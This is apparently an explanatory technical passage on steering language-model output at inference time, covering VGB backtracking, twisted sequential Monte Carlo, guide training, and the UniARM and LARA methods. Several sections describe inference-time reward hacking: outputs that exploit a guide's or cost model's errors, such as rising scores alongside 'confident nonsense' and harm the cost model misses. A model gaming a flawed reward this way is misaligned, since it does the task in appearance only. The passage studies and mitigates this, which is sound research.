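With a consistent guide, the weights for adding a token sum to score(prefix), so VGB is equally likely to add and to erase. Inconsistent scores change this balance. In the second example, the delayed guide can't help VGB choose between 0 and 1, but its scores fall one step after a 0 and rise one step after a 1. This late information is still useful because VGB can erase the last token. When VGB moves, it erases that token 65% of the time if that token is a 0 and 41% of the time if it is a 1.

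This correction leads to exactly the right distribution of finished answers if their scores are exact. To see why, give each connection in the tree the size

base(longer prefix) × score(longer prefix)

At each prefix, VGB picks a connection with probability proportional to its size. In the long run, such a random walk visits each prefix or finished answer in proportion to the total size of its connections. A finished answer has one connection, back to the prefix without its last token. If the answer's score is its true weight w, the size of that connection is base(answer) × w(answer), which is proportional to the answer's target probability. Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes change how long VGB spends on those prefixes, but not the relative frequencies of finished answers.

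The idea comes from theoretical computer science, where Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum used such a walk in 1989 to draw random solutions to combinatorial problems. Their method relied on rough estimates of how many complete solutions each partial solution could lead to. VGB replaces these estimates with a guide's scores and allows for a base model that gives tokens unequal probabilities.

### How many steps VGB needs

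The main theorem makes two assumptions. The scores of finished answers must be exact, and the score of every unfinished prefix must be within a factor 1 + ε of the exact one. Suppose that VGB runs for about

H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/d)

steps, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. If it is then at a finished answer, the distribution of that answer is within total variation distance d of the target. The guide's errors increase the number of steps, by a factor of about 1.5 for ε = 0.1 and 16 for ε = 1, but they don't limit the accuracy. More steps bring the output as close to the target as desired, even if the guide never improves.

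VGB adds and erases tokens about equally often, so the length of the text follows a random walk, which needs roughly H² steps to cover a distance of H. For 1,000 tokens that is about a million steps, whereas per-token steering needs 1,000. VGB may also stop at an unfinished prefix and have to start again, which raises the total to about H³. A known modification that makes the walk stay longer at finished answers reduces the total to about H².

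A learned guide is unlikely to be within a fixed factor of the truth for every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which requires only that the guide's errors be small on average and doesn't need exact final scores. The number of steps grows as H⁵, and the theorem gives a weaker guarantee, that VGB assigns most of the target's answers a probability not too far below the correct one. Picking the best of many VGB samples can therefore still work well.

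The second theorem measures the guide's average error on prefixes drawn from the target. A counterexample shows that accuracy on the base model's text is not enough. The base model writes random 0s and 1s, and about half of the target's probability belongs to one answer, whose first half is all 0s and whose second half is a secret sequence. The guide is exact for the first half but gives no information about the secret. Its average error on the base model's text is still tiny, because the base model almost never writes the first half as all 0s. No sampling method that relies on this guide, even one that backtracks, could find the answer except by luck. The counterexample therefore supports training guides on steered text.

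### Experiments with brackets and Python tests

In the experiments, VGB stops as soon as it reaches a finished answer. This saves many steps but loses the theoretical guarantee, since the first finished answer may not follow the target distribution.

For the main test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer on correctly nested sequences of 32 brackets, of which 80% were square and 20% round. They then had it complete an opening of only round brackets, which was unlike its training data. They trained the guide on 10,000 of the base model's completions of this opening. The table gives the results for 3,000 completions per method, without exact final scores.

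| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Steps per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Per-token reweighting | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB was much more accurate than per-token reweighting but took 23 times as many steps. Choosing the best of 8 candidates at every token gave slightly higher accuracy than VGB with about a third of the steps, but it produced only 18 different correct completions. VGB's main advantage was therefore combining accuracy with variety. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to change direction, cut the number of steps by 80%.

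The errors were often visible early. In a separate analysis of one opening, per-token reweighting most often made its first mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens, and the guide's average score dropped soon after. VGB can go back at that point instead of finishing the answer first.

Rohatgi and colleagues also compared the positions of the opening brackets with those in the base model's correct completions, this time using exact final scores. Across 12 difficult openings, the error averaged 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for per-token reweighting, and VGB did better on every one. The version with momentum did not have this advantage. However, redrawing whole completions until one is correct gives exactly the right distribution without a guide, and the draws can run in parallel. This took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, but it took fewer steps than VGB on two of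 the 12 openings. VGB would save many more steps on longer answers or rarer attributes.

Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B write valid tests for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Both VGB and per-token reweighting used exact final scores, so they compared how closely 1,000 valid tests from each method matched the base model's own valid tests. VGB matched the lengths of the lists better, with an error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for reweighting. Reweighting matched the mix of data types slightly better, though the difference was within the standard error. The share of distinct tests was about the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for reweighting.

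The benefit also depended on the guide's input. In the main Python test, the guide used the average of the base model's internal vectors for all the tokens generated so far. When it used only the last token's vector, VGB was no longer more accurate than reweighting. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that this vector mostly reflects recent tokens. The guide's scores may then not reflect an earlier mistake, and so would not lead VGB to go back and erase it.

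Even without a trained guide, VGB can improve on a simple rule. In one test, the model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method bans every token that contains an "e", but this can lead to a dead end in the middle of a word, as in a sample sentence that contains "hamburgars". VGB used a score of αᵐ for prefixes without an "e", where m is the number of tokens left, and 0 for all other prefixes. With this score, VGB erases more often when few of the base model's likely next tokens lack an "e". GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those of the usual method over a broad range of α.

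### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) methods are statistical methods that follow many possible histories at once and concentrate on the more plausible ones. Zhao and colleagues apply a version called twisted SMC to language models. The "twist" is a function that estimates how good the rest of the text will be, so it serves as the guide.

The program writes K texts in parallel. In the simplest version, each round has three steps:

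1. The base model adds a token to each text.
2. The program gives each text the weight score(new prefix) / score(old prefix).
3. It draws K texts from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

The weight is a ratio because the old score already took effect in the previous round. For example, suppose four unfinished film reviews have each just gained a token and the target is positive reviews.

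| Review | Score before | Score after | Weight | Chance at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 29% |

The program makes four draws. On average, review 1 gets 1.6 copies and review 3 gets 0.25, and review 3 has a 77% chance of getting no copies. The next round might start with two copies of review 1 and one copy each of reviews 2 and 4. The two copies of review 1 can then diverge because the base model samples their next tokens separately.

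In the last round, the true weight of the finished text replaces the guide's score in the numerator. If the guide gave a review 0.9 just before the end and the review turns out negative, its final weight is 0/0.9, or 0. If the guide gave a positive review only 0.1, its final weight is 1/0.1, or 10. As K grows, the samples therefore approach the target despite the guide's errors, as long as the guide never gives a zero to a prefix that could still succeed.

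*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) explains that exact final rewards keep the target correct even if the guide is wrong, but estimates from a finite number of samples generally have bias and variance, and errors in the guide affect the variance. For example, a poor guide may eliminate every copy of a promising opening before its value becomes clear.

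Random resampling differs from blockwise selection, which always keeps the candidate with the highest score. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example of how blockwise selection can fail even with an exact guide. Suppose that an answer consists of 20 random 0s and 1s. If it begins with 1, its reward is 1/512. If it begins with 0, its reward is 1 when the last ten tokens are all 0 and zero otherwise, which makes the average reward 1/1,024. Blockwise selection always starts with 1 and gets a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to the scores starts with 0 a third of the time, and the exact guide then leads to a reward of 1.

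Resampling too often reduces variety, because copies crowd out other texts. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which guides generation with rewards but without training, therefore resamples only when the weights become too unequal. It measures this by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In the example it is 3.2 out of a possible 4. To restore some of the variety lost to copying, the method also uses Metropolis–Hastings steps, which propose random changes to a text and accept or reject them by a rule that preserves the target distribution.

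For some constraints, the guide can be designed by hand. To generate sentences with a particular grammatical construction, *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests giving higher scores to unfinished sentences that already contain words typical of the construction. Such a guide can reduce the variation in the weights without changing the target.

### Steering before resampling

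If the base model proposes the tokens, twisted SMC may need a large K, because most proposals are poor. Zhao and colleagues therefore also draw each token by ordinary per-token steering with the same guide. Before the last round, the weight of each text then becomes

weight = (base model's average of the scores one token later) / score(prefix)

For a consistent guide, this weight is always 1, so no correction is needed until the end. For the faulty guide in the three-token language, it is 1.05/1.1 = 0.955 after an a and 1.05 after a b. The weight after a b is 1.1 times the weight after an a, so resampling exactly offsets the 10% error on average.

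VGB uses the same comparison, erasing the last token more often when the average score over possible next tokens is lower than the prefix's own score. NADO's training penalty is meant to remove this difference.

Twisted SMC processes its K texts in parallel over a fixed number of rounds, while VGB works on one text and may take many steps. But twisted SMC can't return to a prefix once it has discarded every copy of it. Rohatgi and colleagues write that SMC methods usually lack guarantees for a limited amount of computation, and consider it an open question whether these methods could match VGB's guarantees. Their experiments don't compare VGB with twisted SMC.

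Neither method corrects errors in the final reward.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues also propose a new way to train the guide, called *contrastive twist learning*. For each length, the guide implies a distribution over prefixes, in which the probability of a prefix is proportional to base(prefix) × score(prefix). With exact scores, this is the distribution of prefixes among texts drawn from the target. Training raises the log scores of prefixes drawn from the target and lowers those of prefixes drawn from the guide's current distribution. If a prefix makes up 2% of the target samples but only 1% of the guide's samples, its score rises. The guide stops changing when the two distributions match.

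The method minimises the KL divergence from the target to the guide's distribution, which heavily penalises a guide that gives almost no probability to prefixes that are likely under the target. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the divergence to make the program less likely to discard good prefixes too early.

Getting samples from the target is difficult because the guide, which is supposed to make this possible, is still being trained. If the attribute is not too rare, the program can draw texts from the base model until some have it. Otherwise, it runs twisted SMC with the current guide and weights the finished texts by their true rewards. These texts change as the guide improves, so this second form of training is online.

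To measure how close a method comes to the target, Zhao and colleagues also need the sum of base probability times weight over all possible texts. SMC estimates this sum by averaging the weights of the K texts in each round and multiplying the averages together. The estimate is correct on average, and its average logarithm is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true sum. A related procedure that starts from one exact target sample gives an upper bound.

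They tested the guides on toxic stories from a small story-writing model, one-star product reviews from GPT-2 Medium, and *infilling*, where the model writes 15 tokens that must lead into a given ten-token ending. They chose toxic text because developers need examples of rare bad behaviour to test and train models. The table covers single texts written by per-token steering, without resampling. In each cell, the first number is high if the method writes texts that are unlikely under the target, and the second is high if it misses texts that are likely under the target.

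| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| Fine-tuning with DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

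Soft Q-learning trains the guide to be consistent, SIXO trains it to distinguish the target's prefixes from the base model's, and DPG (distributional policy gradient) fine-tunes a language model to imitate the target. Contrastive learning gave the best guide for the first two tasks and was about as good as fine-tuning or better. On infilling, SIXO gave the best guide, and DPG made the best use of exact target samples. These samples are easy to get for infilling because the program can let the base model write 25 tokens and treat the last ten as the given ending.

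These comparisons reveal little about resampling itself, which Zhao and colleagues tested separately on stories that a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such a story by redrawing can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. When the base model proposed the tokens, resampling with the learned guide eventually gave nearly exact samples, whereas weighting only finished stories generally found no toxic ones. Steering with the guide needed several orders of magnitude fewer texts, and adding resampling neither helped nor hurt. This is expected if the guide is already nearly consistent, so the test doesn't show how well resampling corrects for a poor guide.

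A guide that looks accurate can also make resampling harmful. *LatticeSMC* (2026) tests a learned guide on small models that generate sequences in chunks. Across prompts, the guide's predictions explained 90% of the variation in its targets. But resampling chooses among texts that continue the *same* prompt, and the guide ranked those almost at random after the first chunk, where its correlation with much better estimates was −0.04. After the second chunk, the correlation was 0.35. With 32 parallel texts, resampling with this guide lowered the average reward by 0.05 compared with using no learned guide. With a larger model of 38 million parameters, the reward fell by 0.02. The guide had mostly learned which prompts were easy, and that information cancels out when all the competing texts share a prompt.

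## LARA: balancing several guides and setting their strength

VGB and twisted sequential Monte Carlo bring a model's output closer to its target, but developers still have to set that target by deciding how strongly to steer and, if they have several goals, how much weight to give each one. LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), a method from July 2026, calculates the balance between helpfulness and safety from a limit on expected harm.

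### Steering too strongly

Stronger steering also amplifies the guide's errors. Suppose a base model writes three kinds of answer, and the guide scores the rarest kind too highly.

| Answer | Base probability | Guide's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Confident nonsense | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |

Exact steering multiplies each base probability by exp(strength × score), which gives these averages:

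| Guidance strength | Guide's score | True quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.66 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 2.84 | 0.31 | 3.81 |

As the guide's strength increases, its score and the KL divergence keep rising, but true quality peaks just below a strength of 2. At strength 4, 84% of the answers are nonsense.

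Strengthening a guide improves true quality only while the guide's score and true quality are positively correlated among the answers the model writes at its current steering strength. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive this condition for soft best-of-N, which samples one of N finished answers with weights exponential in their scores instead of always taking the top one. They call the point where true quality peaks the *hacking threshold*. They also prove, under some assumptions about the scores, that true quality in ordinary best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows.

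Experiments show the same pattern. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* raised the strength of ARGS from 0.5 to 2. The average reward rose, but the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the competing answer fell below 40%. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* tested best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. As N increased from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

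A reward model's errors about the best answers do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that rank either the best or the worst answers in reverse order. When the best answers are misranked, the win rate can look acceptable at a low KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows, so a test at low strength may not reveal the problem. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that point.

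One remedy is to cap the reward. If all scores lie between 0 and B, steering with weights exp(score/β) makes any answer at most exp(B/β) times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most B/β. A cap prevented the drop in ARGS's quality, but it also removes the differences between answers that score above the cap. With Qwen3-8B on Reddit questions, the cap lowered Controlled Decoding's average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as without steering.

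The reward-shaping paper instead replaces the reward r with

B × σ(α × (r − m))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, α sets how steeply it rises, and m is a threshold that the program estimates for each prompt from ten of the base model's answers. Good answers score near B and poor ones near 0. In the same test, using this score raised the average reward to 3.37 for Controlled Decoding and from 3.26 to 3.40 for ARGS. Across all the tests, GPT-4 rated the new answers at least as good in 59% to 76% of comparisons with answers from the same decoding method using other forms of the reward.

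Khalaf and colleagues search for the hacking threshold with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers scored by both the guide and a trustworthy source, such as a stronger but more expensive judge. In one test, they reversed the scores of the top 5% of 60,000 answers. When N was about 50 or higher, soft best-of-N with a tuned strength achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. The experiments covered only methods that choose among finished answers, not per-token steering.

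### Adding the scores of several guides

FUDGE combined its three couplet predictors by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the attributes are independent. If two attributes always occur together, each with probability 0.5, the probability of both is 0.5, but multiplying gives 0.25 because it counts the same property twice.

The error usually differs between candidate tokens, so it doesn't cancel. Suppose that after another candidate, both attributes have probability 0.25. This candidate should get half the weight of the first, but the products are 0.0625 and 0.25, so it gets only a quarter. In effect, the shared property gets twice the intended guidance strength. For attributes that exclude each other, the product is too high. If each has probability 0.5, the product is still 0.25, although no text can have both.

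Average rewards do not have this problem. The expected sum of two rewards is the sum of their expected values, even when the rewards are correlated, so a program can add two of Controlled Decoding's value functions. Soft values generally can't be added this way because they average exponentials.

Combining guides doesn't reliably cancel their mistakes either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a good ensemble of reward models for the same goal reduces reward hacking, but that the hacking persists if the models share errors.

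Mudgal and colleagues used blockwise CD-FUDGE to combine two rewards, one for helpfulness and harmlessness and a negative one for length. Choosing blocks with the first reward alone also made the answers longer. Adding the length reward returned them to about their original length but lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness, so some of the original improvement depended on length. The experiment doesn't show whether the longer answers were more useful or the models that scored and judged them favoured length. Changing the balance between the rewards required no retraining, whereas PPO, DPO and IPO would have needed a new training run for each combination.

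### UniARM: one guide with adjustable goals

GenARM can serve several goals by training a separate guide for each and multiplying the guides' probabilities, each raised to the power of its goal's weight. *UniARM* points out that separately trained guides can conflict and that running them all is slow. It trains a single guide that takes the weights as input, such as 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness.

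The guide turns a short description of each goal into a vector and averages these vectors according to the weights. It uses the average to compute a scale and a shift for each of its internal features, which all goals share. During training, the program draws random weights and gives the guide pairs of answers labelled for each goal. It also uses pairs labelled by the weighted total, so the guide can learn how the goals interact. Both of the scores described below were lower without these additional labels.

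The experiments varied the weights in steps of 0.1 or 0.2. In each cell of the table, the first number is the *hypervolume*, the size of the region of reward combinations that the method's results match or beat. The second is the average reward, with each goal weighted as the user requested. PARM is an earlier single guide that keeps separate parameters for each goal. All the guides had 7 billion parameters.

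| Guide | Safety, 7B base model | Safety, 65B base model | Assistant, 13B base model | Time for 128 tokens (assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 97.7 / 1.78 | 111.7 / 1.99 | 97.4 / 1.07 | 18.6 s |
| PARM | 109.0 / 2.75 | 120.9 / 3.52 | 119.2 / 1.21 | 8.7 s |
| UniARM | 129.2 / 3.58 | 131.8 / 3.76 | 125.6 / 1.34 | 8.7 s |

The safety tests covered helpfulness and harmlessness, and the assistant test added humor. UniARM had the best results in all three tests and took less than half as long as GenARM, which had to run three guides. However, the reward models that labelled the training pairs also scored the results, so these tests would not show whether the guide exploited those models' errors.

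Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, fine-tune the language model itself to make its goals adjustable. They give it a separate output layer for each goal and mix the layers' logits during generation. They also use a reward model to choose among possible next steps. This helped most when a program could check the answers, as in mathematics, while the fine-tuning helped more for subjective goals.

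### LARA: putting a price on harm

UniARM lets users choose the weights but provides no way to find which weights will make a model safe enough. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026) start from a limit on harm instead. They train a reward model r on judgements of which answer is more helpful, and a *cost model* c on judgements of which answer is more harmful. They aim to maximise the usual objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, while keeping the expected cost at or below a budget τ. Safe RLHF, an existing fine-tuning method, has the same goal.

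To enforce the budget, LARA subtracts a penalty of λ per unit of cost from the reward, which becomes r − λc. (Here λ is not a guidance strength.) For any given λ, the best distribution is the usual target, with weights exp((r − λc)/β). The expected cost under this distribution never rises as λ increases, so if the target at λ = 0 is over budget, LARA looks for the smallest λ that brings it within the budget.

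For example, suppose the base model writes two answers equally often. A detailed one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. At β = 1 and λ = 0, the target distribution gives the detailed answer a probability of 0.73, so the expected cost is also 0.73. If the budget is 0.2, λ = 1 is too low, because both answers then have a combined score of 1 and the expected cost is 0.5. Raising λ to 3 lowers the expected cost to 0.12, which is more caution than the budget requires. At λ = 2.39, the detailed answer has a probability of 0.2, so the expected cost matches the budget.

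With a real model, LARA estimates the price from samples:

1. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, the program weights the answers to each prompt in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β) and computes the average cost.
3. If the average is above τ, the program tries a higher λ. Otherwise it tries a lower one. Each trial halves the remaining range.

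The search for λ reuses the same answers throughout. It minimises λτ plus the soft value of r − λc before the first token, averaged over prompts. The slope of this function in λ is τ minus the expected cost. The function is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

The weight would vary slightly with a different set of prompts, so Chittepu and colleagues recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of their data and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. This took about two minutes.

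They also prove that the estimated weight on the cost approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and answers per prompt grow, but the bound can be extremely loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers weights up to 2, the term for having only 20 answers per prompt exceeds 18,000, while the error it bounds, in the expected cost, can never be larger than 2.

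### Using the combined score with other methods

Once LARA has found λ, any decoding method can use r − λc as its reward. Best-of-N uses it to score finished answers. Per-token methods need scores for prefixes, so Chittepu and colleagues trained both reward and cost guides for PARGS and CD-Q.

The calibrated weight is exactly right only for sampling whole answers from the target distribution, which best-of-N approximates. Chittepu and colleagues recommend making N at least as large as the number of answers per prompt used in calibration, because a smaller N doesn't move as far from the base model. Per-token methods generally produce answers in different proportions, so their expected cost is no longer guaranteed to stay within the budget. LARA also doesn't choose the overall guidance strength, which the experiments set to 2 for all the per-token methods.

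### LARA's experiments

Chittepu and colleagues first fine-tuned the base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, to follow instructions. The table shows results at several budgets for best-of-20 with Llama, where a lower cost means a safer response.

| Budget τ | Price λ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
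| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The expected cost stayed within every achievable budget, but the trade-off became much steeper near the limit of what the base model could achieve. A budget of −4 is meaningful only for this cost model, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores. For Qwen, Chittepu and colleagues used a budget of 0.8.

They then used separate, published reward and cost models to compare answers to 1,024 prompts. With Llama, best-of-20 using LARA's penalty weight for harm gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the base model unchanged. Its answers were more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF did better than both. Without a penalty for harm, best-of-20 gave very harmful answers, while a penalty weight of 2 made its answers less helpful and only slightly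 safer.

The per-token methods (ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q) did much worse, all making the answers safer but less helpful than the base model's. CD-Q was the safest of the three, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to training on expected future rewards. However, this isn't a fair test of how well each method could do, because the same strength of 2 can have very different effects on guides whose scores vary by different amounts.

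LARA did less well when GPT-4o mini rated the answers. The ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with the penalty weight, even at λ = 0. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini didn't clearly separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They may be right, but the ratings would also hardly change if the penalty weight had affected the cost model's scores more than the actual safety of the answers.

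### When the cost model is wrong

The safety guarantee takes the cost model as given and limits only the cost it predicts, so it may not hold if the model is wrong. If the predictions are too low, the true cost exceeds the predicted cost by the average underestimate on the steered model's answers. This can be much larger than the average on the base model's answers, because the combined score favours helpful answers whose harm the cost model misses. Raising λ may make this worse by moving probability from answers whose harm the cost model detects to answers whose harm it misses. The cautious choice of the 97.5th percentile doesn't help, because it accounts only for sampling error in λ.

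Even with a perfect cost model, LARA limits only the average cost. A model can stay within that limit while giving a few extremely harmful answers if enough of the others are very safe. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of expected-cost limits and cite their earlier fine-tuning work, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.
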